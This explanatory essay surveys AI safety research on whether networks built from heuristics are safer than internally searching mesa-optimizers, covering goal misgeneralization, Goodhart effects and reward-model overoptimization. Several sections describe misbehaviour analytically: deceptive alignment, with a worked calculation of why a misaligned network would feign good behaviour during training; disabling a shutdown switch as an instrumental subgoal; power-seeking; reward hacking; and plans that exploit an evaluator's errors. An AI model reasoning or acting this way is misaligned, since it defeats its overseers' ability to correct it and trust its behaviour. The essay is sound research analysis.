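# Are Neural Networks Built from Heuristics Safer than Networks That Search Internally?

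## What searching and heuristic networks are, and what "safer" could mean

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. A training procedure starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to improve the network's score on the *training objective*, a measure chosen by the developers, such as points won in a game or accuracy in predicting the next word of a text. The developers do not choose the method the trained network uses to reach its answers, and they usually do not know what that method is.

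The method could take at least two forms. The network might generate several possible actions, estimate how well each would serve some goal, and take the best. Or it might apply many learned rules of thumb, each suited to particular circumstances, without ever comparing possible actions. AI safety researchers disagree about which form would be more dangerous if training went wrong.

### Search is a matter of structure

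The usual definition of a searching network comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans, strategies or the like for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". The definition depends on the algorithm the system runs, not on how it behaves. The paper's example is a bottle cap, which is good at keeping water in the bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer searched for a way to do that and the cap itself runs no such search.

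Training is an optimizer in this sense, since it searches through possible weights. When the trained network is also an optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues call it a *mesa-optimizer*, from a Greek word for "below", because it is one level below the training process that produced it.

*Internal search* is a computation inside a trained network that generates candidate actions or plans and picks among them by a score. A *searching network* is one whose important behaviour comes mainly from internal search. Its *learned objective* is the goal it uses to score its plans, which can differ from the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for reaching a door in a maze, where every door in the training mazes is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in those mazes, so the agent may learn either goal.

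A *heuristic* is a learned rule that maps a kind of situation to a response without comparing alternatives. A *heuristic network* is one whose behaviour comes mainly from many such rules, with no single goal that they all serve. Barnett (2020), in *malign generalization without internal search*, sketched a very small example, a simulated lunar lander that runs in a loop. If red ground is to the left, it fires the left thruster at 45% and the right at 50%. If red ground is to the right, it does the reverse, and if red ground is directly below, it fires both at 35%. Because all the landing pads in training are red, these rules land it in the right place. The lander never compares possible destinations or evaluates how good it would be to reach them.

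(The word has an older meaning in AI that points almost the other way. In game-playing programs a heuristic is a rule that guides a search toward the branches worth looking at, and *Learning to Play* (2026) names Deep Blue's 1997 chess match against Garry Kasparov as the mark of that approach's success. The heuristics in the present dispute do without the search.)

### One route, found two ways

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to build a tool that finds routes through a city. The ordinary way is to map every street and intersection and run a search algorithm over the map. The alternative is to collect turn-by-turn records of past trips and train a network to predict the next turn.

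Suppose one network plans routes by searching and another by using heuristics. The searching network would hold a map, lay out several routes from start to destination, add up the length of each and return the shortest. The heuristic network would apply a series of rules such as "if the destination is to the north-east and you are on an avenue, go north". On ordinary trips the two might give identical directions. If a bridge closed and the input included the closure, the searching network would discard every route over the bridge and return the shortest one left, but the heuristic network's rules would work only if its training had included something similar enough.

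It is risky to assume that researchers can tell searching networks from heuristic ones by setting detours. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on taxi rides through Manhattan. The networks made legal turns nearly 100% of the time, but the street map that the researchers reconstructed from the outputs had impossible street orientations and flyovers above other streets, and the networks' performance broke down when the researchers added detours. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the real map.

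Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, then examined the inside of one of these networks and found an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the network's internal activity when the taxi was there, with at least 90% accuracy. The network made bad turns because its representations of different intersections interfered with each other, which made it lose track of its location on the map. They write that "a model's behavior underdetermines the mechanisms that produced it," which is the same point as the bottle-cap example, now shown in a real network.

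The way this network uses its map doesn't fit neatly into either category. One mechanism raises the scores of turns that are legal at the current intersection. Another, which Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, raises the scores of turns that lead toward the destination. When they removed the compass, the turns stayed legal but the network became much worse at reaching distant destinations. The network has a map and something like a goal, but neither mechanism lays out whole routes and compares them, so it looks closer to a pair of very good rules than to a route planner.

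### Direct and amortised optimization

*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* (Millidge, 2022) brought a related distinction from statistics into the safety debate. *Direct optimization* computes a good answer from scratch for each problem, as a chess engine does when it examines possible sequences of moves from the current position. *Amortised optimization* learns a mapping from problems to answers in advance, then applies it in one pass. It is called amortised because the learning takes a lot of computation, which is spread over many later uses that each take little.

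The mathematics is short. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, writes $x$ for a problem, $y$ for a possible answer and $f(y;x)$ for the cost of that answer. In the taxi case $x$ would be a start and a destination, $y$ a route, and $f$ the route's length. Direct optimization solves

$$y^\star(x) \in \arg\min_{y} f(y;x),$$

that is, for this particular $x$, it looks for the $y$ with the lowest cost. Amortised optimization looks for something else, the parameters $\theta$ of a model $\hat{y}_\theta$ that turns problems into answers:

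$$\theta^\star \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x)}\,\big\| y^\star(x)-\hat{y}_\theta(x)\big\|^2 .$$

Here $p(x)$ is the distribution of problems in training, and the formula asks for the model whose answers are closest on average to the correct ones. (With routes, "closest" would need some other measure than squared distance. There is also a variant that needs no correct answers, and adjusts $\theta$ so that the model's own answers have a low average cost under $f$.)

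Once training has fixed $\theta$, the model answers a new problem by evaluating $\hat{y}_\theta(x)$, without using the cost function $f$. This can save a lot of computation. In one of Amos's examples, a trained model takes 0.4 milliseconds over a batch of 1,024 problems that take 8 seconds to solve from scratch to the same quality. However, the average in the second formula is taken only over $p(x)$, so it doesn't constrain the answer to a problem that practically never came up in training.

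Direct optimization inside a trained network is more or less internal search, as a commenter remarked under *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a summary of Millidge's post by the pseudonymous blogger DragonGod (2023). A hand-written chess engine also optimizes directly, but it is not a mesa-optimizer, because training did not produce it. Another commenter there pointed out that a language model which always outputs its highest-scoring word is also taking a maximum, but its scores are just outputs of the learned mapping, while direct optimization scores candidate answers against an objective.

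The match between amortised optimization and heuristic networks is looser. Amortised training does not guarantee a heuristic network because, as Millidge notes, running a direct optimizer internally might be the best way for a learned mapping to produce correct answers.

Real systems mix search and heuristics, and DragonGod prefers to treat them as the ends of a spectrum. In AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, trained networks propose promising moves and estimate how good a position is, and a tree search uses both to choose a move. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) describes how each round of training in its successor, AlphaGo Zero, moved the network toward the move probabilities produced by the search, and the improved network then made the next round of search stronger. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) discusses the same combination with a language model in place of the Go network.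 Humans seem to be hybrids too. Millidge cites work in cognitive science according to which people rely on habit in familiar tasks and plan when a task is new and they have the energy.

AlphaGo's search, however, is code that programmers wrote around a network. Anyone who reads the code can see what it searches for. The safety dispute is about search that training might have produced inside the network, where nobody wrote down the goal.

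The boundary can also blur inside a single network. Barnett's lander could grow into an agent whose rules call powerful subroutines, such as one that computes the fastest route to Paris. Barnett still counts this as a system of rules, since the rules decide what happens and when. Hubinger, in reply, called it optimization with an objective that the rules select. *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* suggests that planning in a network may itself consist of heuristics, each a small, simple function learned from the training data.

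### Four things "safer" could mean

A person who calls one kind of network safer might have any of four things in mind.

One meaning of "safer" is that the network is less likely to acquire a wrong aim in training. For a searching network, a wrong aim is a learned objective other than the intended one, such as "red" instead of "door". A heuristic network has no single objective to get wrong, but its rules can still respond to the wrong feature. If Barnett's lander is placed above a red crater and a blue landing pad, it will guide itself competently to the crater.

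"Safer" could also mean that failures do less damage. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways a network can fail in an unfamiliar situation: its skills can stop working, or it can keep its skills but use them for the wrong goal, which is called *goal misgeneralization*. A delivery robot that falls over in the snow has failed in the first way, while one that walks through the snow to the wrong house has misgeneralized its goal. How bad the second failure is depends on what the robot does when it gets there.

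A network could also be safer because people are more likely to notice its problems, preferably before it is in use. Tests catch only the failures they happen to trigger, and looking inside a network helps only if researchers know what to look for. Hubinger and colleagues worry especially about a mesa-optimizer capable enough to behave as if its goal were the intended one.

The last question is how easily people can correct a known fault, by retraining or editing the network, without breaking what works.

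A network can be safer in one respect and less safe in another. Let $p$ be the probability of a wrong aim, $n$ the probability that people notice it in time, $c$ the probability that they can then fix it, and $D$ the damage if it goes unfixed. The expected harm is $p(1-nc)D$. With invented numbers, a searching network with $p=0.2$, $n=c=0.9$ and $D=100$ has an expected harm of 3.8, and a heuristic network with $p=0.5$, $n=c=0.5$ and $D=10$ has an expected harm of 3.75. These are nearly equal even though the damage differs tenfold, so comparing damage alone cannot show which network is safer.

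### The two positions

One view is that searching networks are more dangerous than heuristic ones. A search that works in new situations can also pursue a wrong objective effectively there, so a network's "capabilities might generalize while its objective does not" (Hubinger and colleagues), whereas a heuristic network is more likely to blunder in an unfamiliar situation. Millidge thinks amortised systems are "likely much safer overall" because of how they generalise. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) expect the failures of very capable AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

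The opposing view is that avoiding search adds little safety. Barnett argues that a system of rules could become highly competent and still steer toward a terrible outcome because its rules respond to the wrong feature. Even if such a failure were more like an industrial accident than a deliberate plan, it could still kill many people.

Part of the disagreement goes back to an assumption that Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. They ultimately fear a system that pushes the world toward a coherent but unsafe goal. They assume that search is enough to produce that coherence, but they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for it.

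A heuristic network may also be harder to inspect and correct. If a searching network keeps its goal in one place, people might be able to find it there. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposes finding the goal and pointing the search at a better one. A heuristic network may have no such place. Barnett warns that a tool built to find the objective behind a search would fail on an agent made of rules, especially one whose rules are nested and repeat in complicated loops. Hubinger disagrees, at least about fixed rules, which seem to him easy enough to read. He worries more about an agent whose objective keeps changing in a feedback loop with its own search.

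## How a searching network pursues a wrong goal competently

To plan, a network needs a way to predict what each plan would lead to, which gives it skill, and a way to score the predicted results, which gives it a goal. The case against searching networks starts from the fact that training can get one of these right and the other wrong.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, describe a simple system that searches using two learned models. A world model, $p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$, predicts the next state from the current state and an action. A reward model, $p(r_t \mid s_t)$, predicts how much reward a state brings. The system tries out sequences of actions in the world model, evaluates each with the reward model, and carries out the best one. Improving the world model would normally make the system generalize better. But if the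 reward model has a consistent bias, the improvement will remove blunders while also making the system plan more competently toward the wrong goal.

Training corrects the reward model only where its mistakes reduce the reward. On the podcast AXRP, Hubinger gave an example similar to the maze with red doors. A network learns to solve small mazes that always have a green arrow at the exit, and developers then put it in larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. It might get lost, go to the exit, or go straight to the arrow, and the developers can't tell which from its behaviour in the small mazes.

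Search is supposed to keep the skill working in the larger maze, as it did for the route planner when a bridge closed. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues write in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* that a mesa-optimizer "can immediately optimize its actions in novel situations". A commenter there objected that search generalizes well only if the network can work out which options it has, what each would lead to and how much the results are worth. That objection seems to me to limit where the argument applies, because a network whose world model breaks down in the larger maze will get lost, whatever its goal.

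### Keys and chests

In a small example game, an agent moves through a maze that contains keys and chests. It picks up a key by walking over it, and opens a chest by walking over it with a key, which uses up the key. The training objective is the number of chests opened. In training there are twice as many chests as keys, so keys are the scarce item and collecting them nearly always leads to reward.

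Suppose training produces a planner that has learned to maximize the number of keys it collects. Below are two routes it might compare in a training level and two in a test level with more keys than chests. The numbers are invented.

| Level | Route | Keys collected | Chests opened |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Training: 3 keys, 6 chests | Fetch two keys, opening a chest after each | 2 | 2 |
| Training: 3 keys, 6 chests | Fetch three keys, opening a chest after each | 3 | 3 |
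| Test: 6 keys, 3 chests | Fetch three keys, then open every chest | 3 | 3 |
| Test: 6 keys, 3 chests | Fetch all six keys, passing one chest on the way | 6 | 1 |

In the training level both objectives favour the second route, so training has nothing to correct. In the test level the planner finds both routes, predicts their results correctly, and takes the one that opens only one chest. If the developers gave it more moves and a better map, it would collect more keys.

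Langosco and colleagues built this game, following a suggestion by Barnett, and trained a network to play it from the pixels on the screen. When they tested it on levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the pictures of keys in its inventory, in the corner of the screen.

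A planner whose goal was to collect keys would behave much like this, but so would a network following the rule "go to the nearest key". Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization can occur without mesa-optimization and that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization. The agent's trouble with the inventory looks more like the result of a rule triggered by the sight of a key, although a planner with a poor world model could make the same mistake.

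An agent that plans and one that follows the nearest-key rule would behave differently if the maze contained something new. If a lever opened a closed room holding a hundred keys, a planner whose world model covers levers could work out that pulling it leads to the keys, even if no training level had a lever. The rule-following agent would ignore the lever. The experiment shows that a network can pursue a wrong goal with its skills intact. Search adds the danger that the network can find new ways to pursue such a goal.

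### Subgoals that serve almost any goal

Pulling the lever has no value in itself, but the planner does it because a plan's score depends on everything the plan leads to. Suppose the operators switch the agent off after 40 moves and its world model includes this. A plan that first disables the switch and then collects keys will score higher than one that only collects keys. Disabling the switch would also raise the score if the agent had learned the correct objective, opening chests, because it would have time to open more of them.

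The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some subgoals are useful for almost any final goal, which he called the instrumental convergence thesis. Ngo and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", and they list acquiring resources, influencing other agents and keeping one's present goals as such subgoals.

They also cite a 2021 theorem by the alignment researcher Alex Turner and colleagues. It defines the power of a state as the average value an agent could get from there across a wide range of reward functions. Optimal behaviour for a randomly chosen reward function tends to lead to states with high power. For example, a path might fork, with one outcome on the left (being switched off, say) and a choice of three on the right. If the values of all four outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, the best one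 is on the right three times out of four.

The theorem is about optimal behaviour, however it is produced, so it would also apply to a giant lookup table that happened to be optimal. It is relevant to search because a good planner can behave almost optimally in situations that training never covered, which a table of stored responses could do only by luck.

However, an agent that only has to fetch one coffee has a reason to avoid shutdown for only a few minutes. The worrying cases require both a goal that covers much of the world or a long stretch of time and a world model that includes the operators. Ngo and colleagues report suggestive experiments on language models. In text-based social games, the models fine-tuned to maximize game reward took the most power-seeking actions. In another study, larger models and models with more reinforcement learning (training by reward) expressed more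 desire for resources and for keeping their goals. Both results concern what the models did or wrote, and neither shows that they were planning internally.

### Does deceiving the training process need planning?

When a network acts on a wrong goal during training, it normally gets less reward, and the training procedure changes its weights. This correction fails in *deceptive alignment*, where a network with a wrong goal behaves well during training so that it can pursue that goal later.

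Suppose the network that goes for green arrows has a world model that includes the fact that it is in training. If it goes to the arrow now, it gets one arrow, and training then changes its objective. If it goes to the exit instead, it gets no arrow now, but with probability $p$ its objective survives until deployment, where it could reach 100 arrows. The second plan yields $100p$ arrows on average, so it is better whenever $p$ is above 1%. Ngo and colleagues add that behaving well could also help such a network because people are more likely to trust it and deploy copies of it.

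A planner that looks only at the current maze would compare one arrow with none and go for the arrow, and training would correct it. So deceptive alignment seems to need a goal that extends past the end of training, some knowledge of how training works, and a way to connect the two. This is why people associate it with planning. Ordinary heuristics come from behaviour that earned reward in training, and nothing a network does after training ends can earn it reward during training. A planner can work out in advance that a behaviour will help it reach its goal, even if that behaviour has never done so before.

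Ngo and colleagues describe an apparent counterexample from 2001, in which researchers were evolving digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves and mutate. Nobody would say these programs were planning, yet they evolved to recognize when the researchers were evaluating them, stopped their unwanted behaviour during the evaluation, and resumed it afterwards.

So recognizing a test and behaving differently in it does not require planning. However, evolution also acted on the organisms between evaluations, when the unwanted behaviour could help them reproduce, so it rewarded the whole pattern of behaving one way in tests and another way outside them. Ngo and colleagues class the example as a precursor of reward hacking, or getting high reward by exploiting flaws in how the reward is assigned. They distinguish this from deceptive alignment because one can describe it entirely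 by what happens during training. A heuristic network could learn "behave well when the input looks like a test" if its training rewarded that.

It could also learn the pattern from text. Language models' training data contains many descriptions of employees who work harder when the manager is watching, and Ngo and colleagues cite experiments in which models changed their outputs to match descriptions of AI systems in that data. A model that imitated a story about a deceptive AI might misbehave after deployment without having calculated that it would benefit. The claim that deception needs planning is therefore too strong, but I think a network needs something like planning to arrive at a deceptive strategy that it didn't learn from its rewards or training data.

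### Picking the best of many plans

Search also causes trouble when the learned objective is roughly right, not only when it is plainly wrong, as with keys in place of chests. If the objective's scores contain errors, a planner that picks the highest-scoring plan tends to pick one whose score is too high.

Let a plan's score be $S = V + E$, where $V$ is its true value and $E$ is an independent error, and let both follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The score then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. Since value and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, on average half of a high score is real:

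$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S=s] = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(V)}{\operatorname{Var}(V)+\operatorname{Var}(E)}\,s = \frac{s}{2}.$$

The best of 10 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is about 1.54 on average, and the best of a million is about 4.86. Multiplying either number by $\sqrt{2}$ gives the average winning score, and half of that is the winner's average true value.

| Plans compared | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Overestimate |
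|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

A larger search increases both the overestimate and the true value of the chosen plan. A planner that compares a million plans will choose a much better plan than one that compares ten, even though it overestimates that plan's value by more. So in this model, flaws in the score are no reason to search less.

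The result depends on how often very large errors occur. With normal distributions, huge errors are so rare that a very high score usually comes from a fairly large value together with a fairly large error. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the chance that a plan's error exceeds $x$ is $1/x^2$, for $x$ above 1. Among a million plans, the largest error will typically be around 1,000, while nearly all the true values lie between −5 and 5, so the highest-scoring plan is almost always the one with the largest error, whatever its true value. For a large score $s$, the expected true value in this example is about $3/s$, so a plan with a score of 1,000 has an expected true value of about 0.003, which is hardly better than that of a plan chosen at random.

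*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the error is independent of the true value and has sufficiently light tails, and the true value has no upper limit, then selecting for ever higher scores makes the expected true value grow without limit. If the error's tail is instead sufficiently heavy compared with the value's, the expected true value returns to its level before selection.

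They are mainly interested in language models that developers train against a *reward model*, a network that predicts which outputs people will prefer. Developers often penalize the language model for moving too far from the original model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' output distributions. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. The language model can then reach an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence close to zero by very rarely producing an output that the reward model enormously overrates.

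Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open-source reward models. In one test, they scored 16,000 pieces of text written by a chat model, and the rewards looked approximately normal. The results for random strings of tokens were less clear for one of the models but still consistent with light tails. This is some reassurance about those reward models, but the light-tail theorem also assumes that error and value are independent, and they think real systems violate that assumption.

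Independence matters because heavy tails alone only bring the true value back to its starting point. Search can make things worse than that only if achieving high scores reduces the true value, for example because a plan uses resources for looking good that could have increased its true value.

### What happened with reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this kind of failure. Human judgements are expensive, so they replaced people with a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller proxy reward models on pairs of answers, labelled by which one the gold model scored higher. They then optimized language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

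They optimized in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores gradually change the language model's weights. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold scores followed

$$R_{\text{bo}n}(d)=d(\alpha_{\text{bo}n}-\beta_{\text{bo}n} d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d).$$

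The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend partly on the size of the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes the early gains and $\beta$ describes how quickly they run out. In the best-of-$n$ formula, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at $d=\alpha/\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose that formula after seeing data for $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for $n$ up to 60,000.

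The normal-error model above can't explain a peak, because in that model the true value always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the proxy meeting answers unlike those it was trained on. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well beyond what people want. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the decline was weaker.

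Best-of-$n$ is direct optimization, in which code outside the network does the search, while reinforcement learning is closer to amortised optimization. Both methods over-optimized the proxy score, though reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence to do it. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked fairly similar. Training on a flawed score can therefore give a network habits that reflect the score's errors, even if the network runs no search of its own.

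In reinforcement learning, the damage from optimizing a flawed reward builds up during training, when developers can measure it and stop. But a network that searches internally can optimize its own flawed score again on each new problem, including after deployment.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, later studied methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. They found over-optimization there too, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted it well when GPT-4's judgements were used in place of the gold score.

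Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. In their theoretical model the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, further optimization brings no more gain and risks over-optimization. They tested the dependence on data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely. That is very slow growth: if the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, 500 times as much data would raise it by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues liken the whole process to choosing among independent normal draws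 on the basis of noisy comparisons, which is close to the calculation with plans above.

Their model, like that calculation, includes no catastrophes. They contrast it with the model in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, where an agent that optimizes an objective about outcomes, over a large space of possible outcomes, performs catastrophically with high probability. So theorists can reach either answer with a model of selection, and much depends on what they assume about the outcomes that the score gets wrong.

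### Searching for the evaluator's mistakes

Turner, whose theorem about power came up earlier, argued in online essays in 2022 against building agents that search for the plan they rate highest. In such an agent, one part proposes plans and another evaluates them. Any realistic evaluator will rate some plans far too highly. If the agent can search widely enough, it will find those plans, and they will score higher than plans that are actually good. A more capable planner makes this worse, because it is better at finding the evaluator's mistakes.

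Turner compared a child who cares about working hard with a child who cares about finding plans that their mother would evaluate as working hard. Only the second child has a reason to look for plans that would fool her. Turner argued that developers should aim for agents like the first child, whose values shape which plans they consider, instead of trying to build an evaluator that no plan can fool.

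One objection is that the first child also has to judge plans, and if it searches through enough of them, it may find one that its own idea of "working hard" rates highly for bad reasons. Turner answers that such an agent can foresee this problem. If it cares about working hard, then searching for whatever plan it would rate most highly is a bad plan by its own standards, and it can avoid doing so. This seems plausible for thoughtful people, but it is demanding for a network, which would need a fairly good model of its own weaknesses.

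In the calculation with normal errors, a wider search finds plans that are more overrated but also better, which gives another reply to Turner's argument. His argument requires either errors that can outgrow the true values or plans that gain score by giving up value. That is plausible when the planner can consider any plan, including ones that manipulate the evaluator, but less plausible when it chooses among a few dozen sensible routes through a maze. The danger therefore depends on whether a network searches, how widely it searches, and what its plans can affect.

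### Whether serious danger needs search

This makes search dangerous only in comparison with an alternative. In the discussion under *malign generalization without internal search*, Hubinger thought that a network needs optimization to have capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk, but was "pretty uncertain about that". If this is right, heuristic networks are safer mainly because they are less capable in unfamiliar situations.

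Hubinger and colleagues support the view by comparing plants with humans. Evolution tuned plants' responses directly, and those responses had to stay simple to work across a huge range of circumstances. Humans can work out what to do in environments their ancestors never met, which has let them far outperform other species.

A commenter replied that on realistic tasks a large enough bundle of heuristics might reach any level of performance, and gave the example of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which would still be very good at chess without its tree search. The answer, in 2019, was that AlphaZero without the search played at about International Master level, well short of superhuman, and that its network might be doing some search internally anyway.

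Another commenter invented a game in which heuristics seem useless. Two players take turns adding an A or a B to a string, and after each turn the scrambling function SHA-256 replaces the string with a new one that looks random. After ten turns, the first bit of the result decides who wins. Rules of thumb have no pattern to exploit, so a player has to try out the possible continuations. The first commenter agreed about this game but doubted that realistic tasks are like it.

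Even if heuristics fall short of search, Hubinger's conclusion holds only if they are also too weak to cause a catastrophe. An International Master beats nearly everyone who plays chess. A heuristic network with that level of skill at breaking into computer systems could do a great deal of harm without being the best in the world.

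## How heuristic networks fail in unfamiliar situations

Much of the case for heuristic networks rests on the hope that, far from their training data, they will either keep doing roughly what they did before or stop working altogether. A network that was good at breaking into computers, for example, would be less dangerous if it lost that skill whenever circumstances changed.

### Why behaviour might stay close to the training data

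Millidge argues in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* that a direct optimizer works out each answer from scratch, so its past behaviour doesn't limit what it does next. With enough computing power, it can find actions unlike any it has taken. A chess program that searches needs only the rules and a lot of computation to play arbitrarily well. A network that learns chess from examples needs to see millions of games, and in a position unlike any in those games, its play depends entirely on how well it generalizes.

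Extra computation lets a direct optimizer search further, but it only brings an amortised system closer to the pattern in its data. Millidge gives the example of asking a language model for a textbook from 2100 that explains how to solve the alignment problem. The training text contains no such book, but it does contain speculation about what a solution might look like, so a better model would imitate that speculation better.

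If dangerous behaviour is very unlikely given the training data, a larger and better-trained amortised system should be safer, because it will match the data more closely. Millidge also expects its skills to grow predictably, with diminishing returns, so developers could work out before deployment how it will behave in new situations.

For this to work, the network has to be amortised throughout, because a network that searches internally could depart from its past behaviour as freely as any other direct optimizer. The data also have to make dangerous behaviour rare enough. A model that matched its data perfectly and behaved dangerously once in a million uses would still do so about a thousand times in a billion uses. Finally, the network has to generalize as its developers expect. Millidge calls misgeneralization the primary remaining risk, and it is a large one, because amortised training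 does little to constrain a network's answers to unfamiliar problems.

### Drives that depend on context

Millidge sees *shard theory* as a description of amortised systems. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed it to explain how human values form. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a person whose friend smiles. The smile activates the person's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke. Over time this produces a "shard", an influence on the person's decisions that is active only in some contexts.

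*Shard Theory*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, applies the same idea to artificial networks. When a shard's activity leads to reward, training strengthens the circuits behind it, and similar inputs become more likely to activate it. If learned drives work this way, a drive to collect keys would be strong in a maze with keys in sight and inactive in most other places, so the agent would have no reason to turn the rest of the world into keys.

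The safety benefit depends on what counts as a similar input and on whether the shards stay separate, since they might merge into one goal. Shards can also be more complex than simple reflexes. Pope and Turner describe them as bidding for and against plans, so a shard for fruit juice would bid for whichever plan the agent expects to lead to juice. An agent like that does some planning, even though no single goal governs it.

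### The argument against a goal slot

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) go further and criticise the picture of an AI as a general engine for achieving goals, plus a "goal slot" that specifies what the engine should achieve. On that picture, changing the slot's contents would redirect the whole engine. Belrose and Pope instead expect training to produce a collection of heuristics that activate in different contexts. People might find it convenient to say that the collection has a goal, but they would be describing behaviour that the heuristics already produced.

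Their main reason is that an engine that could serve any goal would be inefficient. It would have to store information that is useless for its present goal, and it could not use shortcuts that work only for that goal. They add that, in practice, training a whole network for one task generally works better than assembling it from separately trained, reusable parts. This argument is most convincing for a network with a narrow job, because a network that has to follow thousands of different instructions has more use for machinery that accepts different goals.

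Belrose and Pope also argue that a goal inside a network might not matter much even if it existed. They imagine a hospital planning system that uses a language model to generate $N$ possible plans for an operation and a classifier to estimate how likely each is to end in a malpractice lawsuit, then picks the plan with the lowest estimate. This is internal search with an explicit objective. They think that with a large $N$ the system would find plans that exploit quirks of the classifier, such as having the staff clean the operating room forever and never operate, rather than plans to blackmail the administrators or hack its own server. The classifier learned from records of ordinary medical plans, so nothing in its training would make it give blackmail an extremely low estimate.

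Belrose and Pope put the chance that future AI systems will spontaneously start scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their argument is a fair reply to a story about a scheming hospital computer, but patients who need surgery would be no better off if the computer failed them without scheming. The argument covers this kind of ordinary misgeneralization much less. Belrose and Pope list as an open question which learned patterns become more influential in unfamiliar situations.

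Belrose and Pope illustrate the difficulty with the philosopher Jerry Fodor's question of whether a frog snapping at a fly is aiming at flies or at little black dots. They hold that the question has no precise answer, and that evolution could work without one because it only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. Snapping at black dots is good enough where nearly all of them are flies, but not in a tank full of black beads.

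### The lander and the red crater

Barnett's lunar lander has the same problem as the frog. Its rules steer it toward red ground and ignore the surrounding pair of flags that actually makes a patch of ground a landing pad. The table shows what the rules do in four landscapes, the last two of which are additions to Barnett's example.

| Landscape | What the rules do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Red landing pad to the left | Left thruster 45%, right 50%, then both 35% once the pad is below | Lands on the pad |
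| Blue landing pad to the left, red crater to the right | Left thruster 50%, right 45%, then both 35% once the crater is below | Lands in the crater |
| Blue landing pad, no red ground | No rule applies and the thrusters stay off | Falls |
| Red crater behind a cliff | The same as without the cliff | May hit the cliff |

In the second landscape, the steering works perfectly but takes the lander to the wrong place. Better sensors wouldn't help, because the lander already locates the red ground correctly. Barnett admits that a safe landing in a crater is hardly a catastrophe, and suggests imagining a vehicle that drives off into the crater when it should have stopped and waited for instructions.

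Hubinger described a larger agent of this type as an optimizer with a piecewise objective, one that changes with the situation. Barnett replied with the example of a person who has been told to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. One can invent an objective that this person maximizes, but it will only repeat the instructions. One could likewise say that a calculator maximizes the probability of giving whatever outputs its program gives. Because this kind of description fits any system, it doesn't help predict what a particular system will do.

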